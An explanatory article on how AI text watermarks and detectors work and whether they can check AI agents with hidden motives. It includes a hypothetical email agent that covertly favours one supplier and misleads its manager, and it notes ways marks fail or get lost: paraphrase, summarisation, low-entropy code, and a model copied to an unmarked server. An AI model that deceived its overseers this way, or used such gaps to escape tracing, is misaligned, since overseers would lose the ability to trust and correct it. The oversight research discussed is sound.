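# Text Watermarks and AI-Text Detection as a Check on AI Agents with Hidden Motives

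## What a watermark, a detector and a hidden motive are

A text watermark, or mark for short, is a statistical pattern in the word choices of an AI language model. Readers cannot see it, but a program with the secret key can detect it and estimate how likely the text is to have come from that model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, began using text watermarks in 2026, largely because the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark what their systems generate.

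The Act is about telling people where content comes from. Some people also propose using the same pattern as a check on AI systems that act on their own and might hide their goals. Whether a watermark can serve as such a check depends on what it is evidence of, which is easiest to see from how a language model produces text.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or sometimes a single character. *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026) uses the text "The capital of Germany is" as an example. Software first turns the five words into five numbers (785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374), since the model works on numbers. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. "Berlin" gets nearly all of the probability and "Tuesday" almost none. A separate program, the sampler,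 picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text. A 300-word English email takes roughly 400 rounds of this process.

In many rounds, no single token is clearly the most likely. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would both do and "sugary" would not. A random number picks between the suitable words, and the reader loses nothing either way. Entropy is how much real choice the model has over the next token, and it varies a great deal with the kind of text. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, points out that there are many ways to write a children's story, fewer to write correct computer code, and only one to reproduce the Declaration of Independence.

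A watermark is a pattern in these free choices. In Claude's case, the sampler replaces its arbitrary random number with one computed from the secret key and the few preceding words. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are as good as random to everyone at the table, but an observer who knows pi and has a record of the game could later work out where they came from. The mark reader is the program that does this for text. It uses the key to test whether the word choices fit it more often than chance would explain. An exact quotation or a sum carries little or no mark because the model has little or no choice about what to write.

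### Agents and hidden motives

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as sending messages, running code or browsing the web. It is built on a language model, which writes tokens that form either messages to people or commands ("search the mailbox for this name", "send this file"). Ordinary software carries out each command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command, until the job is finished. A person may read only a small part of what the agent writes, and by the time they do, much of it has already had its effect.

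Suppose a furniture maker has an agent handle its email. The agent answers routine questions, chases late deliveries, and sends the purchasing manager a summary of timber suppliers' offers every Friday. Two suppliers, Alder and Birch, are competing for a yearly contract, and the agent quietly favours Alder. It forwards Alder's quotes within the hour and Birch's on the day of the deadline. It reminds Alder, but not Birch, about a missing certificate. The Friday summary mentions Birch's one late delivery and leaves out Alder's two. Every sentence in these emails is true. When the manager asks why Alder keeps coming out ahead, the agent points to Alder's lower price, which is real but did not decide the ranking.

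This agent has a hidden motive, meaning an aim that steers an AI system's behaviour and that the system does not disclose to the people overseeing it. If the firm had told the agent to prefer Alder, say because Alder is a sister company, the aim would not be hidden from the firm. An agent that forwarded quotes late at random, from both suppliers alike, would not have a hidden motive either, because it would have a fault but no aim. "Motive" here means a consistent pull towards one outcome, whatever its origin, and does not imply feelings or consciousness. The pull might be an accident of training, somebody with access to the system might have put it there, or Alder might have slipped instructions to the agent into an email. In any of these cases the manager would have trouble noticing it, because each email looks reasonable on its own.

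### Three questions about a text

A reader of the Friday summary can ask which system wrote it, whether it is true, and what its writer wanted. The first question is about provenance, meaning where a text came from and which system produced or processed it. The answers to the three questions can vary independently, although people easily confuse them because a trustworthy source, a true statement and a decent purpose often occur together. An agent with no hidden aim can write something false because it worked from an old price list, while the agent that favours Alder writes only true things. A human clerk whose cousin works at Alder could have typed the same slanted summary, word for word.

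A watermark gives limited evidence about which system wrote a text. Anthropic explains that someone with the watermark's key can estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a passage. They cannot distinguish a passage that Claude wrote from one it heavily edited, confirm that a person wrote an unmarked passage, or recognise the output of another company's model, which would have a different key. The mark also does not identify the user. If the Friday summary tested positive, the manager could therefore conclude that a Claude model probably contributed to the wording, but she could not tell whether her own firm's agent or somebody else's Claude account produced it.

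An AI-text detector is a program that judges, without a key, whether a text is machine-written from its style and statistics. Developers usually collect samples from people and from language models and use them to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort its inputs into groups. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Text*, a survey of these methods, describes several features that a detector can use. One is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, computed from the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each successive word. Language models concentrate on common patterns, so their text tends to score lower than people's more varied writing. Vocabulary, punctuation and emotional tone can also serve as features. Anthropic mentions another clue, AI models' frequent use of the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]".

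A detector usually indicates only whether a machine or a person wrote a text, while a watermark can also identify which company's model wrote it. But a detector can work on text from models that don't add a watermark, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Pangram, one of the best-known detectors, tends to do very well in independent evaluations but is not foolproof, according to the Reuters Institute.

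A digital signature is a cryptographic stamp attached to a message that proves who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. The sender's computer calculates the stamp from the exact text and a private key that only the sender holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the stamp, and changing a single comma makes the check fail. If the furniture maker's mail server signs every outgoing message, Birch can be sure that an email came from that server and arrived intact, but cannot tell whether the agent or a clerk wrote it.

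A signature and a watermark behave differently when somebody copies the text. Suppose the clerk pastes three paragraphs by the agent into a new email and signs it with his own key. The signature identifies the clerk as the sender, while the watermark, which is part of the wording, still points to the model. A signature is easy to delete, whereas a watermark stays with the words and may survive light editing, though it gives only a probability. Developers use both for images. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes signed metadata in the file, which can record how somebody made or edited an image and who signed that record, alongside a watermark in the image itself, which may remain after a screenshot or a change of format has destroyed the metadata. A watermark can also contain a signature. *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language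 Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) presents a scheme that embeds a cryptographic signature in the generated words, with a private key for writing the watermark and a public key for checking it.

None of these tools tests whether a text is true or what its writer wanted to achieve. OpenAI states on its help page that provenance signals do not guarantee accurate content, and a signature is equally valid on a false invoice and a correct one. OpenAI also states there that its public checker for images, audio and PDFs does not identify who created the content or why, and that its text detector reports only whether it found a watermark.

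### Detection rate and false positive rate

Two rates describe how often watermark readers and AI-text detectors make mistakes. The detection rate is the share of watermarked texts that a watermark reader flags, or the share of machine-written texts that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that a watermark reader wrongly flags, or the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags.

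OpenAI's own test results give realistic values for a small count. At a target false positive rate of 1%, *Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In** reports, OpenAI's reader found the mark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, on subjects such as psychology. Take 200 passages of that length, half of them marked and half not:

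| | Reader reports a mark | Reader reports no mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked passages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Unmarked passages | 1 | 99 | 100 |

The detection rate is 80 out of 100 marked passages, and the false positive rate is 1 out of 100 unmarked passages. A positive result is strong evidence here, since 80 of the 81 flagged passages are marked. A negative result is weaker evidence because 20 of the 119 unflagged passages, about one in six, are also marked.

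These proportions depend on how many of the passages are marked. If only 20 passages in a batch of 1,000 carry a mark, the reader, at the same rates, finds 16 of them and also flags about 10 of the 980 unmarked ones, so more than a third of its flags are wrong. This is why Srinivasan thinks that even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for many practical uses, such as spam detection or education.

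Whoever runs the test can set a stricter threshold, so that the reader reports a mark only when the pattern is stronger. This produces fewer false flags but more misses. Longer texts improve detection without adding false flags, because they contain more free choices to count. The same reader found about 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI reported much lower detection rates on mathematics, where the wording is less free. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, the length of the texts and their subject. Many of the furniture maker's emails would be shorter than 150 words, and the 80% figure is probably too high for those.

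### Three positions

People who discuss text watermarks as a safeguard against AI systems with hidden motives take three main positions.

One view is that a watermark is a useful extra check. If a developer builds it in and makes it hard to remove, overseers can trace text back to a system without relying on the system's own reports about itself.

A watermark does not reveal an agent's motives. The furniture maker's agent would leave the same kind of pattern in a fair summary as in one that favours Alder.

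Others think overseers should watch for missing watermarks. If every message from an agent is supposed to carry a watermark and one doesn't, another system may have written it or somebody may have tampered with it.

A person can hold more than one of these views at once. The purchasing manager could use marks to confirm that the approved model wrote the agent's longer emails, and treat an unmarked one as a reason to investigate. She could also accept that she can't tell from either result whether the agent prefers Alder, and compare how it handled the two suppliers' quotes to find out.

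## How a text watermark is written and read

A watermark replaces the sampler's random number with numbers computed from the secret key and the preceding text. Before the sampler chooses each token, a program computes one such number for every token in the vocabulary. *TextSeal2*, a study from Meta (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), computes the numbers from the key and the last three tokens. To read the watermark, a detector recomputes the numbers at every position, which requires the text and the key but not the prompt.

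Schemes differ in how the keyed numbers influence the choice of word. To compare them, suppose that in Anthropic's sentence about the weather, the model gives "overcast" a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%.

### Aaronson's rule

In 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed one way to use the numbers. Each candidate token i has a probability p_i from the model and a keyed number r_i between 0 and 1. The sampler picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i).

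Suppose the key gives "overcast" the number 0.5 and "grey" the number 0.9. "Overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.8), or about 0.42, and "grey" scores 0.9^(1/0.2), or about 0.59, so the sampler picks "grey". If the keyed number for "overcast" had been 0.7, it would have scored about 0.64 and been picked instead. The exponent is larger for an unlikely token, so that token needs a keyed number close to 1 to be picked.

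The handicap exactly preserves the model's probabilities. "Grey" wins when the number for "overcast" is smaller than the fourth power of the number for "grey". If the number for "grey" is r, this happens with probability r^4, and the average of r^4 over all values between 0 and 1 is 1/5, which is the 20% that the model gave to "grey". Sander and colleagues describe the general case as a race. Candidate i runs a lane of length −ln r_i at speed p_i, and the first to finish becomes the next token. The lane lengths follow an exponential distribution, so each candidate wins with a probability proportional to its speed.

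To test a text, the mark reader recomputes r for each token in it and adds up ln(1/(1−r)). A token with r = 0.5 contributes 0.69, one with r = 0.9 contributes 2.30, and one with r = 0.99 contributes 4.61. In text from another source, the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average contribution is 1. Marked text has more high values because tokens with a high r were more likely to be chosen. In an illustration by Sander and colleagues, ten scored tokens add up to 23.9, compared with an average of 10 for unmarked text. About one in 2,200 unmarked texts of that length would score at least that high.

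Once the key and the preceding tokens are given, Aaronson's rule leaves nothing random, so a user who sends the same prompt twice gets the same answer twice. *MirrorMark* (2026) contrasts this with SynthID-Text, whose sampler keeps some randomness of its own. To avoid these repeated answers, Sander and colleagues blend fresh noise into every keyed number before the token is chosen, which makes answers vary again but weakens the mark.

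### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a watermark that can be detected with little more than counting. At each position, software uses the key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest. It then adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of green against red by e^δ. The model can still write a red token when no green token fits.

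The mark reader rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If a text has T tokens and nobody marked it, about γT of them should be green, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1−γ)T). The test statistic is the distance of the actual count G from that expectation, measured in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

In a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, chance would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If 130 tokens are green, the score is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Under the normal approximation, roughly one unmarked text in 90,000 would score at least that high. At a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is about 2.33, so 117 green tokens would be enough to flag the text.

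The green list changes which words the model tends to write. With δ = 2, e^δ is about 7.4. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, the probability of "overcast" drops from 80% to 35%, and in the opposite case it rises to 97%. The loss is much larger than the gain because "overcast" started at 80% and could gain at most 20 points. Its average probability over all the ways of colouring the two words is 73%. A smaller δ would bring the average closer to 80% but leave fewer surplus green tokens for the mark reader to find.

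### SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. *MirrorMark* describes a tournament of L rounds that starts with 2^L candidates drawn from the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token can enter many times. The sampler pairs the candidates at random. For each round, the key determines a score for every token in the vocabulary, which *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) describes as a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, with ties broken at random, and the winners compete in the next round under new keyed scores until one token remains.

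In a single round with two candidates, if "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast". That happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so "grey" wins 36% of the time. If the scores are reversed, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so it wins 96% of the time.

*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) gives a formula that produces the same result without a real tournament. In each round, software multiplies a token's probability by 1 + g − ḡ, where g is the token's score and ḡ is the total probability of all tokens that score 1. For "grey" this gives 0.2 × (1 + 1 − 0.2) = 0.36, as before. Without this shortcut, a tournament of 30 rounds, the most that Sander and colleagues tested, would need over a billion candidates for every token. Google's documentation describes SynthID Text as a logits processor, a component that adjusts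 the model's scores before the sampler uses them.

The table below applies the green list and one tournament round to the weather sentence. The four combinations of keyed scores are equally likely.

| Words that the key favours | Probability of "overcast", green list with δ = 2 | Probability of "overcast", one tournament round |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 80% |
| Neither | 80% | 80% |
| Only "overcast" | 97% | 96% |
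| Only "grey" | 35% | 64% |
| Average | 73% | 80% |

The tournament's gains and losses cancel exactly for any probabilities and any number of rounds, as long as two candidates meet in each match. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates this theorem from the SynthID paper.

A mark reader tests a text by looking up each token's score in every round and averaging the scores. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. In the weather example, the chosen word scores 1 in 58% of first rounds and in slightly over 57% of second rounds. The excess over 0.5 shrinks because each round tends to leave one word more dominant. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) shows that every existing scheme that stacks rounds without shifting the average has this problem. A mark reader can allow for it by giving early rounds more weight, and *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*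 uses weights that decline linearly from 10 to 1. The benefit seems small, since weighted and plain averages performed about equally well in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025).

### Effects on the quality of the text

Researchers call a scheme distortion-free if the probability of each next token, averaged over all possible keys, equals the model's own. Aaronson's rule and SynthID-Text's two-candidate tournament meet this definition, but the green list does not. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) lists worse output among users' main claims against Claude's watermark, which follows the SynthID-Text approach. The blogger Sean Goedecke answers this common complaint with the odds from the example above. If a model gives "overcast" an 80% chance and "grey" a 20% chance, it will write "grey" a fifth of the time with or without the watermark.

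Google DeepMind also tested how watermarking affects quality with live users of Gemini, its chatbot. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of the model and compared how often users gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Across nearly 20 million responses, neither rate differed significantly between marked and unmarked text. A sample of that size would reveal even a small drop in average satisfaction. But the ratings are weak evidence of quality on a particular kind of work, such as long programs, where users may not notice a slightly worse answer for weeks.

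OpenAI similarly says that in its tests, its watermark did not affect its models' capability or speed, or how their answers read (statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex*, 2026).

The "distortion-free" guarantee is weaker than its name suggests, because a company does not change its key for every answer. After a given run of preceding tokens, a fixed key always favours the same words. In the weather example, it might give "grey" a 36% chance in every conversation that reaches that point. Each user sees a normal sentence, but someone who collected thousands of answers to the same prompt might notice that they were less varied than the model's own probabilities would produce.

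The same thing can happen within one text. When a phrase recurs, the next token gets the same keyed numbers as before, which pushes the model towards continuing the phrase in the same way. Sander and colleagues found such repetitions at 16% of positions when a model reasoned at length about everyday questions, and at 34% when it reasoned about programming exercises. One remedy is to leave repeated positions unmarked. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* cites a proof that this preserves the probabilities of whole sequences as well as single tokens, but those positions then add nothing to the mark. A mark reader also has to count each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. Otherwise, if a person repeats a slogan ten times, a single chance match could be counted ten times and trigger a false positive.

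### textGrain

OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, explicitly limits how much of the model's randomness the key may use up. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the scheme's mathematics, based on OpenAI's technical report.

At each position, the key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into blocks, and software adds up the model's probabilities within each block. The key also fills a table with random-looking numbers, with one row per block and a fixed number of columns. Sander and colleagues used 256 blocks and 256 columns when they rebuilt the scheme for their tests. An optimisation then spreads each block's probability across the columns, giving as much as possible to the cells with high numbers. Each row must add up to its block's probability, and all columns must have the same total. The key picks one column. The sampler uses fresh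 randomness to draw a block from that column, then draws a token from the block in proportion to the model's probabilities.

The weather sentence fits into a table with two blocks and two columns. "Overcast" is in one block and "grey" in the other, and the keyed numbers favour "grey" in column A.

| | Column A | Column B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overcast" | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| "Grey" | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
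| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the key picks column A, "grey" has a probability of 0.18/0.50, or 36%. If it picks column B, the probability is 4%. The average is still 20%, so textGrain is also distortion-free. Without a watermark, "grey" would have 0.10 in each column, and the choice of column would make no difference.

An entropy budget, β, limits how far the optimisation may move away from that even spread by capping the share of a token's entropy that the key may remove. In the table above, the key removes about 18%. At a budget of zero, the key has no influence and the text carries no mark. A larger budget makes the mark easier to detect and repeated answers more alike.

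The mark reader rebuilds the blocks, the table and the column, then looks up the keyed number in the row for the token that appears in the text. It converts that number to a value Y between 0 and 1 and adds up ln(1/(1−Y)), the same sum that Aaronson's reader uses. It needs only the text and the key, as Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* (2026) also reports.

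The extra randomness makes the mark harder to detect in predictable text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee study how predictable a very long text can be before its mark becomes undetectable. Let Δ be the combined probability of all tokens except the most likely one. In an unedited text of n tokens, Aaronson's rule leaves a detectable mark if Δ stays well above about 1/n. With a fixed number of columns, textGrain needs Δ to stay well above about 1/√n. For 10,000 tokens, these limits are very roughly 0.01% and 1%.

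The small table helps explain the difference. "Grey" has a total probability of 0.20, so column A can hold at most 0.20 of it, and the key can never raise the word's chance above 40%, however large the budget. Under Aaronson's rule, the right keyed numbers can make even a rare token certain. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee support this explanation with a toy scheme that removes as much entropy as textGrain but lacks its column structure, and that remains detectable where textGrain does not.

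The preprint also examines OpenAI's test. With a fixed number of columns, the simple sum detects the mark wherever any test based on the same scores can, but its miss rate falls more slowly than under the best possible test. These results concern very long texts and do not predict the detection rate for a 200-token email. The preprint leaves the detailed proofs to a longer version.

### Why length and entropy limit every scheme

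A token that the model was certain to write gives a detector no evidence of a watermark. Under Aaronson's rule, the model picks such a token whatever its keyed number is, so the token adds 1 to the score on average, just as in unmarked text. The average rises to 1.5 when the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, and to about 2.9 when it chooses among ten such tokens. If "overcast" has an 80% chance and "grey" has a 20% chance, the average is about 1.4. Sander and colleagues prove more generally that, in distortion-free schemes, the evidence from a token can never exceed the entropy that the key removes from it.

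Most tokens therefore give only slight evidence, so the mark reader has to combine many of them. With a green list, if 65% of tokens are green and γ is 0.5, z equals 0.3 × √T. This gives 4.2 for 200 tokens, 3.0 for 100 and 2.1 for 50, which falls below the 1% threshold. United Nations University quotes Anthropic's warning that very short passages contain "too little text for a reliable signal".

Predictable tokens weaken detection disproportionately. If half of the 200 tokens are forced, they are green only by chance. If the other half is still 65% green, the green count falls from 130 to 115 and z falls to 2.1, the same as for a 50-token text with no forced tokens. Making half the tokens predictable therefore lowers z as much as cutting three quarters of the text, because the forced tokens add noise as well as diluting the signal.

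A mark reader can recover part of this loss by giving predictable tokens less weight. In tests by Sander and colleagues, this weighting raised detection in 200-token answers by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the scheme. The mark reader needs a language model to estimate how predictable each token was. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) argues that using the original model for this is slow, takes a lot of computing power, and might expose the model to theft.

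Computer code is known to be hard to watermark. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) identifies it as a low-entropy task, and much of what an agent writes is also low in entropy. When the furniture maker's agent forwards a quote, the sampler has almost no choice about the tool name, address or file name, so the command carries hardly any mark, but it has far more choice when the agent writes the Friday summary.

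With a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI detected about 80% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and about 95% at 400. If all passages had equally strong marks, the square-root rule would predict about 98% at 400 tokens. The shortfall probably means that some passages have much less entropy than others, and extra length helps those less. Extrapolating from OpenAI's results with the same rule gives a detection rate a little below 50% at 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, which is the length of many business emails.

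Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch* lists cooking recipes and mathematics among the subjects with much lower rates, since quantities and standard instructions leave few free choices. All these rates are for unedited text, and even swapping some words for synonyms lowers them.

According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI found that textGrain did at least as well as the other schemes it tested, including SynthID-Text. Results from Sander and colleagues at Meta partly agree. They used a stricter false positive rate of 0.1% and chose settings that kept answers equally varied across schemes. Their versions of textGrain and SynthID-Text each detected 89% of 200-token answers to everyday questions, and Meta's TextSeal2 detected 91%. On 256-token solutions to Python exercises, the rates fell to 46% for textGrain, 50% for SynthID-Text and 55% for TextSeal2. OpenAI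 has not published textGrain's code, so Meta's version may differ from the one in ChatGPT, and Meta has an obvious interest in the comparison. The drop from prose to code is more reliable than the ranking because it appears in all three schemes.

The software that serves a model can also weaken a mark. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The large model keeps the tokens that pass and adds one of its own at the end of each round. These added tokens made up 37% of the text in Meta's tests. The simplest way to mark them without slowing the system is to use a different key from the one used for the drafts, but the detector cannot determine which key belongs to which token. With two keys, detection in 200-token answers fell from 89% to 67% for textGrain and from 89% to 50% for SynthID-Text. OpenAI's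 own method for textGrain raised textGrain's detection rate back to 84%, but the system produced 5% fewer tokens per round. TextSeal2 reached 89% without that loss of speed by reusing what remains of the keyed race when the large model adds its token.

In the study, watermarks were hardest to detect in competition mathematics. With speculative decoding and 2,048 tokens of each answer, TextSeal2 detected 41% of marked answers, and textGrain, using OpenAI's own method, detected 38%. The other schemes detected between 7% and 22%. These rates were far lower than those for 200-token answers to everyday questions, even with ten times as much text.

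## The case for a mark as an extra check on AI systems

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, has argued publicly for watermarks as a defence against AI systems themselves. In late January 2025, shortly after President Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI, Hoel urged the new administration to make AI companies watermark their models' output. Most of his reasons concern people who misuse AI, such as students who cheat or foreign actors who try to sway elections with bots. His last reason is that a watermark would make malicious AIs trackable, because an agent "loosed into the online wild" would leave "a statistical trace in its wake". He includes both petty scam bots and agents with goals of their own.

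Hoel wants a legal requirement because he thinks a watermark at a single company would have little effect, and companies were reluctant to go first. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism*, Aaronson says that every company worried about losing customers to rivals. Willison (2024) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on an April 2023 survey in which people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But OpenAI had some evidence for the companies' worry, because nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users it surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text and a rival did not. The EU's rules have since reduced this problem, and Anthropic counts around 190 signatories to the code of practice on marking.

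Aaronson claims much less for watermarks than Hoel does. He told Axios that they would not save the world from the Terminator but were "at least a start". His case for them is mostly about human misuse. In his 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he said that most of the harmful uses of GPT he could think of depended on hiding GPT's involvement, so a watermark would counter most of them at once. In the same talk he listed eight approaches to aligning a very powerful AI, including off switches, debates between AIs and a kind of lie detector that reads a network's inner layers. He presented watermarking separately from these eight, as something that could go into a current product and address a real safety worry.

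Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked Aaronson in 2023 about systems that try to deceive their overseers. Aaronson replied that if an AI could hide its plans perfectly until it acted on them, the problem would look impossible. He found it more plausible that the ability to deceive would develop gradually, and that people would see clumsy attempts first. He was defending research on current systems in general, but the point also supports watermarks, since the first agents with hidden motives may not be good at concealing what they do. In late 2025, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson answered colleagues who care more about superintelligence than about AI-written term papers. He said watermarking raises the general question of whether anyone can "stamp" an AI so that its outputs are always recognisable as its own.

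Nobody seems to have written a full case for using a text watermark as a check on an AI's hidden aims. People mostly mention the idea informally, in interviews, blog posts and forum comments. Longer forum posts tend to be about feasibility. *Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?*, for example, works out the shortest text that could hold a watermark.

The strongest case for a watermark probably starts from the fact that the sampler adds it. Aaronson describes his scheme as a wrapper around the neural network that never changes anything inside it. An agent with a hidden motive has to do much of its work through text, and overseers can't rely on what it tells them about itself. The agent doesn't have the key and doesn't decide whether the watermark is applied, so the evidence doesn't depend on its honesty.

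The check works only while the provider's own software runs the model. An agent that roams the web from Anthropic's servers would leave marked text, but if it copied its parameters to a rented server and ran them with an ordinary sampler, its text would be unmarked. Hoel's argument is therefore weakest for an AI that has fully escaped its developer.

### Tracing a text to its provider

Suppose a dozen furniture makers receive emails from an unknown trade association urging them to stop buying from a supplier called Birch. Birch sends the emails to the companies that run the main language models, and each company checks them for its watermark with its own key. A company that finds its watermark can search its records for the account that produced the text and, if necessary, shut the account down.

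The watermark only helps with the first step. Anthropic's mark does not identify the user, so the provider still needs logs to find the account. It could therefore skip the watermark and search the logs from the start. Brookings lists this approach, called retrieval-based detection, among the main ways to detect AI text.

Aaronson's main objection to letting outsiders check text against a provider's logs is privacy, because they could learn what other people have used GPT for. A competitor could submit "Birch will close its northern sawmill in March", and a match would show that GPT had written that sentence for someone. Filan suggested storing only a scrambled fingerprint of each text, as websites do with passwords. But people copy single paragraphs and change words, so the provider would have to match fragments, and Aaronson thought this would again start to reveal other people's use. He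 still favours keeping logs for cases such as crimes. Investigators could use a watermark to identify which company's logs to search, instead of searching every company's.

Testing a text against many companies' keys also raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten mark readers each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, an unmarked text has almost a 10% chance of being flagged by at least one. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each reader would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, so it would miss more marked texts or need longer ones.

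Investigators also have to trust the provider's answer. Filan imagined the police asking OpenAI whether its model had written a letter that helped terrorists. OpenAI would have a reason to say no, and nobody else could repeat the test because the key is secret. Publishing the key would let others run the test, but it would also let anyone forge the mark and blame OpenAI for text it never produced. Aaronson wanted a scheme in which anyone could check the watermark with a public key but writing it required a private key, and said he did not know how to build one. Fairoze and colleagues proposed such a scheme later that year.

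Tracing is closest to practical use. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators and law enforcement among the organisations that can request access to its mark reader. There does not yet seem to be a public case of a watermark leading investigators to a misbehaving agent.

### Linking accounts that work on the same project

A provider can also check the text that users send in for watermarks. A commenter on Filan's 2023 forum post *Watermarking considered overrated?* proposed this as a way to find projects split between several accounts.

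The commenter's example is a more capable version of ChaosGPT, a 2023 bot instructed to destroy humanity. One of its tasks might be to search a program for security holes. Seen alone, the request could come from someone who wants to fix the program or someone who wants to take over thousands of computers. Monitoring every request from the account could probably reveal which. But the operator could avoid detection by using one account to make the plan, another to find the holes and a third to write the attack.

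But these accounts would have to exchange text. If the first account's output carries a watermark and ends up in the second account's input, the provider can detect the watermark, connect the two accounts and inspect the whole project. This could also expose an agent that opened extra accounts on its own initiative. Of the proposed uses, this one comes closest to checking motives, because it gives overseers the context that makes a harmless-looking step suspicious.

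A mark like Anthropic's would not show which account the incoming text came from. The provider could give every account its own key, but it would then have to test each text against every key and raise the threshold to avoid chance matches. In the earlier green-list example, where 65% of a marked text's tokens are green, an average marked text reaches the threshold for a 1% false positive rate after about 60 tokens. Keeping the total rate at 1% across a million keys would require about 350 tokens. The provider could instead write an account number into the watermark, which takes 20 bits for a million accounts and also requires longer texts. In both cases, Anthropic would have to give up its assurance that nobody can trace a watermark to a user.

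A provider could keep the shared key and treat a positive test as a reason to search its logs for the matching text. This protects users better, but a provider that has the logs can find exact copies without a watermark. The watermark would mainly save work by showing which inputs to search for, and it might catch lightly edited text that an exact search would miss.

Many of the links would also be innocent. If the furniture maker's agent writes to Alder, and Alder uses Claude to answer its email, marked text passes from one account to another several times a day. A link would be useful only alongside other signs of trouble, such as accounts with the same payment details or requests that fit together into an attack.

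The commenter also recognised that if a weaker AI summarises the text before the second account receives it, the summary may keep the instructions but lose the watermark. Much of what agents send each other is also code or short commands, which carry only a weak watermark. No provider seems to have announced that it links accounts in this way, and the proposal has apparently not been tested.

### Keeping machine text out of training data

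In another comment on Filan's post, someone who apparently co-wrote the work it cites suggests that developers could use watermarks to remove AI-generated text from their next model's training data.

The case for a mark comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which treats a language model as a predictor of how a text would continue. That prediction depends partly on who is likely to be writing. Suppose somebody gives the model the title of a brilliant research paper dated 2040. If the model predicts that an AI would write that paper, it will imitate the kind of AI it predicts. If that AI is deceptive, the model may produce deceptive text, even though nothing in its own training rewarded deception. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes giving models inputs that lead them to predict humans rather than malign AIs.

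Filtering would support this by giving the model fewer examples of AI writing to imitate. The developer would run mark readers over the collected documents and discard those that test positive. Unlike the other uses, filtering is meant to prevent a hidden motive from arising, but it does nothing about an agent already at work.

False positives matter less here than in an accusation against a person, since the developer only loses some training data. The developer can therefore use a loose threshold. In the same green-list example, accepting a false positive rate of 10% instead of 1% raises the share of marked 100-token passages detected from about 76% to about 96%.

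Losing that much data may do little harm to a model's performance. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, researchers filtered training data to remove dangerous biological knowledge. Their blocklist removed about 10% of the data and had little negative effect on most benchmarks. But they filtered by topic, so their results do not show that removing AI-generated text makes a model less likely to imitate deceptive AIs.

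Incomplete coverage is a bigger obstacle. People had been publishing ChatGPT's text for more than three years before OpenAI introduced its watermark, and all of that text is unmarked. A developer would also need to test enormous amounts of data with its competitors' keys, or persuade them to test it. And a model can learn about deceptive AIs from novels, news and safety research written by people, which a filter for machine text would not remove.

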